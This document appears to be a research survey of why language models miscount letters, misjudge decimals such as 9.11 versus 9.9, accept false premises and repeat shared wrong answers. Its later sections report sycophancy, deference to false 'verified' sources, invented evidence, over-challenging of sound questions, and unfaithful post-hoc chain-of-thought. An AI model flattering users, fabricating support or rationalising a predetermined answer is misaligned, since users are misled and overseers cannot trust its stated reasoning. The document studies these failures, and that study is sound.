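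The direct answers show that tokenization isn't the only problem. On the longer strings, GPT-4o mini was right only 7.9% of the time even when every letter was a separate token, hardly better than with plain text. To count many letters, the model needed both separate letter tokens and space to write down the total. The separators may also have helped in other ways, such as by making it easier for the model to keep its place in the list. Random strings of a's and b's also differ from words, whose spelling a model can learn in training.

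Fu and colleagues picked 10,000 real words at random from a list of about a third of a million and asked eight models to count how many times each letter appeared in each word, without showing any reasoning. Their prompt used "strawberry" as a worked example, with the correct count of three r's. A model failed on a word if it got any of the letter counts wrong. GPT-4o, the best model, failed on 17% of the words, and the four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63% to 74%.

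They then looked at which words caused the errors. The best predictor was the number of repeated letters, meaning a word's length minus its number of different letters. "Unbelievable", for example, has 12 letters but only 8 different ones, so it counts as having 4 repeated letters.

| Feature of the word | Correlation with errors across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Number of repeated letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |
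| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 |

To test the effect of tokens more directly, Fu and colleagues looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. Error rates were similar whether the two occurrences were in the same token or in different ones. Most models also rarely reported letters that weren't in the word, so they seemed able to identify a word's letters but not to count how many times each occurred. Fu and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is counting and that tokenization plays no fundamental role.

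Their evidence supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if the model received each letter separately, because the two r's are usually in tokens with other letters, whether or not they share one. The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much tokenization hides a word's letters, since splitting a word into more tokens makes its letters more visible. The models also answered directly, and in Zhang and colleagues' test, separating the letters of long strings made little difference to direct answers either. The two sets of results are therefore easier to reconcile than the two conclusions.

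### A default answer

Fu and colleagues also suggest that models may tend toward low counts because most letters occur only once in a word, or not at all. When a letter occurred two or three times, most wrong counts were too low. Such a tendency would produce a systematic error.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found a strong default of this kind in small open models. They gave 12 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions overwhelmingly gave a single number, usually 1, which was right for only a third of the prompts.

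Without chain of thought, a majority vote over many samples from a Qwen model that always prefers 1 would be wrong on nearly every word where the letter occurs two or three times. The Llama models gave 1, 2 and 3 about equally often across the whole test. The researchers recorded only the top answer to each prompt, so these results don't show whether a Llama model's samples would vary on any one word.

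The models' internal states contained more information than their answers. Datta and colleagues trained probes to read the letter count at the last token of the word. The probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even on new words and when the model answered incorrectly. They were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The last layers also tended to lower the probability of the right number relative to the model's answer.

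Datta and colleagues interpret this as the model working out the right count and then suppressing it. It is safer to claim only that the information is present but the model doesn't use it reliably. A probe learns to extract a count from examples with known answers, so its success doesn't show that the model calculates the count itself. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also describes failure at a simple counting task as a problem of routing information inside the model.

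### Training a model to count letters

If tokens made letter counting impossible, extra training wouldn't help unless the tokens changed. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. They trained it on 7,790 words, each paired with the correct number of r's, then tested it on 7,790 other words. They also trained separate versions on a's and on m's. The table shows how often each version miscounted.

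| Version | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.3% | 13.0% | 11.8% |
| Trained to count r | 0.7% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| Trained to count a | 8.4% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Trained to count m | 5.3% | 13.0% | 0.6% |

Training didn't change the tokens, so they can't have made the task impossible. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains, but this can't explain why training on r's also reduced the errors on m's from 11.8% to 1.6%. GPT-4o probably already had a good deal of information about where the m's were, and training on r's taught it to use that information. It isn't clear why the training hardly helped with a's.

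Rabe and colleagues took the opposite approach and added spelling to the model's input. Their "spelling bee" embedding of a token *t* is

*e*(*t*) = ½ × [*w*(*t*) + (1/α) × Σᵢ *R*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ)], for *i* from 1 to 16

where *w*(*t*) is the ordinary embedding and *c*ᵢ is an embedding of the token's *i*th byte, which for plain English text is its *i*th letter. *R*ᵢ marks the letter's position in the token, and α keeps the spelling part about as large as the ordinary part. The model still processes the same number of tokens, but each one now carries its own spelling.

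Two models of about 800 million parameters were trained on the same data in the same order, one with the spelling added and one without. On 2,450 questions about how often a letter occurs in a word, the model with spelling was right 27.4% of the time and the one without was right 12.6% of the time. When asked which letter stands at a given position, they were right 16.2% and 10.3% of the time, respectively. Neither could reverse a word. On a single prompt about "strawberry", the model with spelling answered 3 and the one without answered 2.

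The improvement is evidence that hidden letters cause some of the errors. But the model with spelling still miscounted almost three times out of four, so there must be other causes too. Both models were far smaller than commercial ones and answered without a chain of thought.

### Why spelling the word out helps

When a model spells out a word, as in "s, t, r, a, w" and so on, the letters are usually separate tokens that later steps of its chain of thought can read. The model can also write a running count instead of keeping the total in its internal state. This works only if the model can spell the word, which most models can do for common words.

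Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it went through the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. The chain of thought printed in the paper spells the word "D-E-E-P-S-E-K", with one E missing. This didn't affect the count of Ds, but it would have made a count of Es wrong.

Correct spelling doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In a response printed in *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), a model first misspells "strawberry", then spells it correctly and numbers the letters from 1 to 10. It puts an r at positions 3, 8 and 9, yet concludes that the answer is 2. That is a common wrong answer to this question, but we can't tell from one response whether the model strongly preferred it or just lost track of what it was counting.

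Voting can help once the model writes out its reasoning. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) compared several ways of reasoning on four word-based counting tasks and found that a majority vote consistently outperformed the others, though adding more samples brought no clear gain. With reasoning, GPT-4o approached 100% accuracy, so much of its 17% error rate in Fu and colleagues' test probably came from having to answer directly.

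### After "strawberry" became famous

By November 2025, the leading models answered the original strawberry question correctly when asked directly. Rabe and colleagues still found small variations that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini got wrong. Gemini failed, for example, when they misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a parenthesis. Made-up and misspelled words caused other errors. They needed only a few attempts to find these failures, but they published a selection of screenshots, so we can't tell from these how often the models failed.

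In January 2026 they collected more screenshots as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. Models could also have learned the answer from online discussions, as with the car wash question. Either way, a right answer to the question no longer shows that a model can count letters. A model that has memorized the answer 3 would be right about "strawberry" but wrong about a misspelling with four r's, the same kind of mistake as giving the familiar answer to an altered puzzle. All its samples could agree on 3.

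### Why 9.11 can seem larger than 9.9

Tokenization may also explain the decimal error. Ni notes that 9.11 often splits into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". The parts before the decimal point are equal, and 11 is larger than 9 as a whole number, so a model could wrongly judge 9.11 to be larger. But 0.11 is 11 hundredths, while 0.9 is 90 hundredths.

In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B compares 9.11 with 9.8. Its output states that the whole parts are equal and that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. This fits the token explanation, but a person who sees every digit can make the same mistake, so the model may also have learned the wrong rule from its training text.

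Another explanation is that 9.11 comes after 9.9 in many texts. Version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.9, September 11 is later than September 9, and verse 11 of a chapter follows verse 9. A model trained on many such numbers could apply the same order to decimals and wrongly answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

The two explanations are compatible, since splitting off "11" as one token would make it easier for a model to read 9.11 as a version number or a date. But they predict different errors. If tokenization were the only cause, models should make the error with almost any pair in which the smaller decimal has more digits after the point. If confusion with versions and dates were the cause, the error should depend more on the particular numbers and the context.

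*Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025) includes an example that fits the token explanation slightly better because it uses negative numbers, and versions and dates don't have minus signs. GPT-4o correctly stated that the greater of two negative numbers is the one closer to zero, but then claimed that −9.8 is closer to zero than −9.11. The example doesn't rule out the other explanation, because the model could have compared 9.8 and 9.11 first and dealt with the signs afterward.

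Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested five pairs of decimals on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Given a question-and-answer prompt, the model was wrong about 9.8 and 9.11 and about 10.9 and 10.11, but right about 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25. A model that compared the digits after the point as whole numbers would have failed on all five. Date order doesn't predict the pattern either, because August 12 comes after August 7 and March 25 after March 4, yet the model got both of those pairs right. The September 11 attacks may make 9.11 an unusual case, but this wouldn't explain the error with 10.11, and five pairs are too few to settle the question.

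### Repairing the error in one model

In Sandoval's test, whether the model compared 9.8 and 9.11 correctly depended on the prompt's format. At temperature 0, it was wrong in all 1,000 runs with the question-and-answer format and in none of 1,000 runs with a simpler one ending in "Answer:". The paper gives the error rate for the model's standard chat format as 95% in one place and 100% in another.

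These runs are not 1,000 independent samples, because the temperature was 0. The result still shows that changing the format can reverse the model's most common answer, which drawing more samples with the same prompt wouldn't do.

Sandoval then located a part of the model that could switch the answer between right and wrong. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads that weigh the earlier tokens separately. He ran the simple prompt, saved the attention patterns in layer 10, and inserted them while the model processed the question-and-answer prompt. The answer was then correct in all 1,000 runs. The reverse swap produced the error in every run. Replacing a whole layer made the model generate gibberish, and replacing the attention patterns in layer 9 or 11 didn't correct the answer.

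Sandoval numbered the heads from 0 to 31 and reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough to correct the error, while seven or fewer failed. No combination of odd-numbered heads corrected it. At least 60% of the attention pattern also had to come from the working prompt. He suggests that even-numbered heads specialize in comparing numbers, with enough duplication that any eight are sufficient.

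The swap in both directions is good evidence that attention in layer 10 affects the answer to this question. The wider claims have much weaker support. The study repaired only one model, and the repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11, the only other pair with the error. The paper reports success on 80% of the five pairs, but three of them never had the error, so the repair fixed only one. An appendix also gives the question-and-answer prompt as the example of the working format, although the main text reports that this prompt always fails.

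The claim about "any eight" heads also needs checking. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight heads out of 16, so trying each one 50 times, as the paper describes, would take more than 640,000 runs. The paper reports only "more than 3,000" runs in total, so it is uncertain how many combinations Sandoval tested. The repair also isn't a practical remedy, because it needs a prompt that already gives the right answer.

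### Comparing numbers in different notations

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, report that models made no errors when comparing two numbers in the same notation, but did make errors when the notations differed, as in whether 5.7 × 10² (570) or 580 is larger. GPT-4.1 was right on 94.2% of these mixed-notation questions, but seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored only 50% to 70%.

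As with letter counts, the open models' internal states contained better information than their answers. A probe of those states identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. The answers from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were right about 50% of the time because both models almost always chose the second number. A vote among many samples would therefore almost always be wrong when the larger number came first.

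Additional training raised the open models' average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. Accuracy rose to 94.8% when the training also rewarded internal states from which a probe could read the right comparison. This extra reward helped six of the seven models and slightly hurt the other. The researchers used generated questions in a fixed format, so the gains may be smaller on ordinary text.

### Number handling in 2026 models

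Ni tested newer models on 44 combinations of task and number format. The tasks included comparing decimals, counting digits and doing arithmetic. The table shows the share of answers that were exactly right. Gemini 3 appears twice, at its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
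| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

When comparing decimals, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at least 90% accurate on much longer numbers than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did, while Gemini was better at counting digits. Ni attributes such differences to the models' tokenizers. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size, training data and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the tokenizers' effect.

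More reasoning helped Gemini mainly with longer numbers. Accuracy on those rose by 29 percentage points for arithmetic and other step-by-step tasks, compared with 9 points for tasks such as comparing numbers and converting between formats. Ni attributes this difference to the chain of thought, which lets the model write down intermediate steps but doesn't change the tokens in the question. The high reasoning setting used about 21 times as many tokens per question and lowered accuracy on shorter numbers.

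Ni ran these tests at temperature 0, so they don't show how often repeated samples would give the same wrong answer. The averages also don't show how the models handle a short question such as whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9. That pair, like the strawberry question, is now well known, so less familiar decimals would make a better test.

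## Why do models accept a false premise in the question?

A question with a false premise can have no answer of the kind it asks for. When asked for the year of Einstein's second Nobel Prize, a model may name a year instead of pointing out that he won only one. Every sample starts from the same false premise, so the model may accept it in most samples.

### Presuppositions, leading questions and opinions

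A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without claiming it. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example "As you know, we've completed the wall." The word "know" presupposes that the wall is complete. The presupposition remains if we negate the sentence or turn it into a question ("Do you know that we've completed the wall?"). Answering yes or no to that question accepts the presupposition, so a listener who disagrees has to interrupt and object.

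There are other ways to bring a false claim into a question. The Great Sphinx of Giza stands west of the Nile, so each of these contains a false claim:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral question | Is the Sphinx east of the Nile? |
| Leading question | The Sphinx is east of the Nile, isn't it? |
| Stated opinion | I think the Sphinx is east of the Nile. Which side is it on? |
| False presupposition | Why did the Egyptians build the Sphinx east of the Nile? |

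The first three ask about the claim itself, so a direct answer corrects it. The last asks about something else, and a direct answer leaves the error in place. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found this difference in the model Minerva-7B, which could correct a falsehood when asked to but accepted it when the question merely assumed it. (A neutral question can also get a false answer if it concerns a popular myth, but then the wording isn't the cause.)

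People accept presuppositions too, if they are plausible. Sieker and colleagues note that if a speaker mentions having to take their dog to the vet, we would readily accept that they own a dog, but if they mentioned their penguin, we might question whether they own one.

### Two explanations

One explanation is that models learn to answer questions as asked, because most questions have true presuppositions and are usually followed by an answer rather than an objection. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labeled 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and found false presuppositions in only about 13. A model that always answers the question as asked will therefore usually be right to do so.

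The other explanation is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. During post-training, developers often reward responses that people rate highly. If people prefer responses that agree with them, this training makes agreement more likely, whether or not the user is right.

Both explanations can be true, but if the question's framing is the cause, a model should accept a false premise even from a user who shows no opinion, while sycophancy should make it agree more when the user seems more convinced. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training on human ratings, but the studies below tested only finished models.

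### How the strength of the assumption matters

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into requests at five levels of presupposition. At level 0, the user asks whether the claim is true. At level 1, the user has heard the claim and wants to know more. At level 2, the user calls it widely accepted and asks for evidence. At level 3, the user asks for help with an article that confirms it, and at level 4, the user demands a report that confirms it.

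GPT-OSS 20B, one of the six models tested, labeled whether each response, including its own, agreed with the claim. Its labels closely matched those of three people on about 400 responses. The table shows how often four of the six models disagreed with false claims.

| Model | Reasoning | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Off | 72.7% | 47.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Medium | 78.8% | 63.4% | 29.6% |
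| Qwen 3 32B | Off | 73.2% | 65.1% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | On | 78.9% | 67.9% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Minimal | 79.2% | 63.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Medium | 79.2% | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Off | 82.9% | 74.6% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 84.0% | 76.4% | 58.8% |

Reasoning raised accuracy at level 4 for all six models. It clearly reduced the drop in accuracy from level 0 for four of them, but not for Qwen 3 32B or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

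Stronger wording also made models agree more with true claims. From level 0 to level 4, the accuracy of GPT-OSS with reasoning off rose from 46.8% to 75.7% on true claims but fell by 57 percentage points on false ones, so the wording mostly made it more likely to agree.

The levels differ in the task they set as well as in how strongly they assume the claim. Levels 3 and 4 are writing assignments, and a model may write a one-sided report because the user asked for one, as it would write a persuasive essay. GPT-OSS with reasoning off lost 57 points, 32 of them after level 2. The 25 points lost by level 2 are better evidence about ordinary questions, though even there the user states the claim openly instead of just presupposing it.

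The researchers also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the chain of thought expressed uncertainty. In most of those, it then made a small factual error while assembling evidence and built on that error until it reached a confident wrong conclusion. About 12% of the 240 responses invented evidence, nearly all of them at levels 3 and 4. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that models treat agreement as what the user wants (sycophancy), but they didn't test this explanation separately.

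### Political events that never happened

Sieker and colleagues used presuppositions in the strict sense. They wrote 1,104 German prompts, each of which took for granted that a leading politician had done something at another party's conference. In one, they asked whether the far-right AfD resented that its leader, Tino Chrupalla, had held a language course at a conference of the center-right CDU. They ran each prompt three times on each model, and people classified the responses.

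| Model | Rejected the premise | Accepted it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4% | 91.5% | 6.1% |

(The paper's text puts Llama's rejection rate at 50.05%, but its tables support the lower figure.)

GPT-4o rejected 94% of the false premises about unlikely activities, such as karaoke, but only 74% of those about likely ones, such as speeches. It also did worse when the two parties were politically close. To reject a plausible event, a model has to recognize that it never happened, and people seldom write that a speech didn't take place. The researchers expected people to reject all these premises but didn't test this.

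The results fit the frame explanation better than sycophancy, because the user expresses no opinion for the model to agree with. A general tendency not to correct users could still contribute.

### Deferring to a source or to a user

A model can also follow a wrong statement because of its apparent source. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note with a wrong answer to trivia questions. One version attributed the answer to "the verified source", and in the other the user claimed to be an expert and to be "pretty sure" of it. The table shows how much each version changed the share of wrong answers, in percentage points, for five of the eight models.

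| Model | Verified source | User |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 practically ignored the user but often followed the source, so agreement with the user can't be the only reason models adopt false information from a prompt. The wording may explain part of the gap, since "verified" sounds more certain than "pretty sure". Following a source can also be reasonable. Qwen3.5-27B got 25% of the questions wrong without a note, so a source that really was verified would often have improved its answers.

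Kumar and Chopra also looked for a difference inside the open models by measuring how each note shifted a model's internal state on average, then removing that shift while the model answered. In GPT-OSS, removing the source shift cut agreement with the wrong source by 77.5 points and slightly raised agreement with the user. Removing the user shift affected agreement with the user more (16.1 points) than agreement with the source (9.4 points). The effects were less distinct in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source shift cut agreement with the user by 37.2 points, about as much as removing the user shift did (33.8).

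A model's tendency to flatter users seems partly separate from its tendency to repeat a wrong search result, so training it not to flatter may not stop it from repeating the result. If the program puts the same search result in every prompt, that result can affect every sampled answer.

### Do repeated samples accept the same premise?

Neither Sieker and colleagues nor Sathyanathan and colleagues report how often all the samples for one prompt accepted its premise. But both ran some models three times per prompt, so their averages limit what that rate could be.

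Mistral 7B was sampled three times per prompt and did not accept the premise in 8.5% of its responses. Even if each of those responses came from a different prompt, they would cover only about 25% of the prompts, so all three samples accepted the premise on at least 74%. GPT-OSS with reasoning off was right in 15.5% of its responses to false claims at level 4. At most 23% of those requests could have had a correct majority, which takes two right responses out of three. With medium reasoning, the limit is 44%. By the same method, most of GPT-4o's responses rejected the premise on at least 76% of the political prompts, so a majority vote would have handled most of those prompts correctly.

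A model can accept the same false premise repeatedly and still give different answers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters, on 76 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model gave a confident answer to 75.0% of them. When the researchers drew five samples per question and withheld the answer if the samples disagreed, the share fell to 2.6%. The model usually accepted the premise but invented different details each time.

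This rule also withheld the answer to about 72% of ordinary factual questions, but the accuracy of the answers given rose from 42.7% to 82.8%.

Whether a vote selects an answer that accepts the false premise depends on how the invented answers are distributed and which responses the program counts. Suppose a question asks for a year, 40% of the samples object to its premise, and the other 60% are spread across a dozen years. The objection wins if the program counts it as an answer. If the program counts only years, it discards the objections and returns an invented year.

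Some false premises point to a single answer. Wang and colleagues use a question about the year in which Anne Frank gave birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe. Samples that accept the premise could easily all give 1749, the year Goethe was born, and with 60% of the samples, that answer would be the most common.

### The cost of checking premises

Telling a model to look for false assumptions can help it catch them, but may also lead it to challenge sound questions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on 240 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half contained a false presupposition and half were sound. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B explicitly challenged none of the questions. With an instruction to point out false assumptions, Llama challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions, and Qwen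 challenged 76% and 78%, respectively. Llama objected to one sound question by claiming that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

If 13% of questions have a false premise, the share of Llama's challenges that are justified is

0.13 × 0.74 / (0.13 × 0.74 + 0.87 × 0.57) ≈ 16%

Wagner improved on this by using a probe of the model's internal state to select the 35% of questions most likely to have a false premise, and adding the instruction only to those. Llama then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, which would make about 31% of its challenges justified. The model's confidence in its answer was much less useful than the probe. Across five small models, it separated false premises from sound ones little or no better than chance (AUROC 0.50 to 0.58).

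Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off with several methods. They graded responses from 1 to 5, where 5 means the model fully corrected a false premise or answered a sound question normally. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash on questions about cancer, without retrieved documents. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, is the average score if 13% of questions have a false premise.

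| Method | False premises fully corrected | Sound questions answered normally | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |
| List the presuppositions and check each one | 57% | 63% | 3.80 |
| Prompt tuned only on false premises | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| First ask whether the question has a false assumption | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |

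The last method wrongly rejected 94% of the sound questions, though it would look excellent on a test that contained only false premises. Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to errors in fact-checking. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash the presuppositions of the cancer questions one at a time, it recognized 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. It did better on simple facts about people and places, accepting 74% of the true presuppositions.

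They conclude that answering directly works best when false premises occur at a realistic rate. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the prompt tuned on both kinds of question had about the same average score and corrected many more false premises. The average counts both kinds of error equally, but accepting a patient's false belief about cancer may do more harm than questioning a true one. The 13% rate comes from only 100 general questions, and the researchers expect a higher rate in medicine.

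### Newer models

Some developers have made clear progress. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that, before late 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsensical premises at least half the time on a test called BullshitBench. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus models then began objecting more than 70% of the time. Arena reports that the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models were far ahead of all others on the test's second version, which put 100 nonsense questions to over 80 models. However, every question is nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

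In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, the report that developers release with a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on that card, the model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These tests predate the leading models of late 2026.

The averages also don't show what effect voting would have, because a model's failures could vary from sample to sample or recur on the same questions.

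## Why do separate chains of reasoning reach the same wrong answer?

Samples with different reasoning can still reach the same wrong answer. They may share an early mistake, such as a misreading of the question, and then continue from it in different words. Or the model may already be likely to give that answer before it starts to reason, and then write a justification for it.

A preference like this would affect every sample. Before the program draws the first token, the model has processed only the question, so its internal state is the same each time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

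### A wrong first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, measured how much a model's final answer depends on the start of its chain of thought. They drew 64 samples for each of 60 AIME problems from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, stopped the reasoning there and made the model answer. When this early answer was wrong, the final answer after full reasoning was 40% less accurate on average. Hard problems could cause both a wrong first step and a wrong final answer, but accuracy still dropped by 33% on the easier problems and 43% on the hardest.

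In a second test, they gave the model a correct solution as its first step, with the stated answer removed. In another version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. This change cut the model's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-8B's from 71.4% to 37.0%.

Models therefore often fail to recover from a bad start. The study doesn't show that separate samples make the same bad start, because for the first test the researchers left out problems that all 64 samples got wrong, which is where a shared misreading would matter most.

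### Signs that the answer came first

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested whether models justify answers after the fact. They used pairs of yes/no questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", whose correct answers must be opposite. They sampled ten responses to each question in 4,834 such pairs. They flagged a pair if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other and its errors matched a general lean toward yes or no on that type of question.

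Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to answer "no" to both of two questions about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it compared their hemispheres and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 samples. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 samples, enough to make a majority vote wrong. These wrong answers often relied on the claim that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

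The share of flagged pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. In every flagged pair, the model was right at most half the time on one of the two questions, so drawing more samples would rarely help there.

Samples can agree on an answer even when the model can't reliably state the facts behind it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, answered "yes" in all 25 samples when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and "yes" in 23 of 25 when asked the reverse. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 but placed *Puratchikkaaran* before or after it, depending on the question. When asked for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, it gave years from 1987 to 2013.

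Another explanation is that the wording of a question changes which facts the model recalls, and those facts then determine the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. For a typical model, only the facts changed in about half of the flagged pairs, which different recall could explain. In about 18%, the model used the same facts but switched arguments, which different recall can't explain.

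They also trained probes on the internal state of Llama 3.3 70B before it reasoned, to predict how often the model says "yes" to a given type of question. On types left out of the training, the best of many probes explained about two-thirds of the variation. Part of the model's tendency to say "yes" or "no" therefore exists before it reasons, although this probe predicted averages and not individual answers.

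### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, predicted individual answers from a model's internal state at the last token before its chain of thought. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions with two possible answers. Their probe used the difference between the model's average state at that token when it went on to answer "yes" and when it went on to answer "no". The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. AUROC measures how well the probe separates responses ending in "yes" from those ending in "no".

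| Task | Accuracy without chain of thought | Accuracy with it | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a historical statement anachronistic? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is a social action acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is a sports statement plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does a conclusion follow logically? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on the logic task, where reasoning helped the model most, so the model probably reached some of those answers during the chain of thought. But reasoning can help even when the answer is predictable. The probe predicted Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to the anachronism questions almost perfectly, yet a chain of thought raised the model's accuracy on them from 75.2% to 87.0%.

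To test whether this early information affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the yes/no difference to the model's internal state as it wrote. This often reversed correct answers, and more often than random changes of the same size did. The model sometimes wrote a false statement that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion didn't follow from it. The researchers kept adding the difference up to the last token, so it may have partly changed the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. Adding the difference also changed few answers in the one reasoning model they tried.

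Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decided whether to use a software tool. A probe predicted the decision before the first reasoning token with an AUROC above 0.90 on both sets of tasks, and this early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. After the researchers pushed its internal state toward using a tool, it concluded in its reasoning that it should set the volume to 100.

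Early preferences also appear in much larger models. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, at each step of its reasoning. On a general-knowledge test, the probe predicted the final answer with at least 90% confidence at every step in 215 of 522 responses. On GPQA Diamond, the probe started close to chance and improved as the reasoning went on, so the model seems to have reached its answers to these harder questions by reasoning.

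However, a probe may detect the answer a model is about to mention rather than one it has settled on, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while another identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. For Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to detect than the next answer the model mentioned. The two tests differ in too many ways to tell what caused the reversal.

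This objection mainly applies to probes used in the middle of a chain of thought, so it weakens the results of Cox and Esakkiraja less, since they measured the model's state before the chain began. None of these probe studies checked whether the wrong answers shared by most samples are the ones the model favored in advance, which is a larger gap in the evidence.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

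If models often settle on an answer early, a longer chain of thought might not make their wrong answers more varied. Althoubi tested this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have a reasoning mode that can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one is a weaker test, because the two usually differ in size and training too. Each model answered 1,171 questions, drawn from five tests, eight times in each mode at a temperature of 0.6. The models still wrote about 1,400 tokens per question with reasoning off, compared with 6,300 with it on, so the experiment compares shorter reasoning with longer reasoning.

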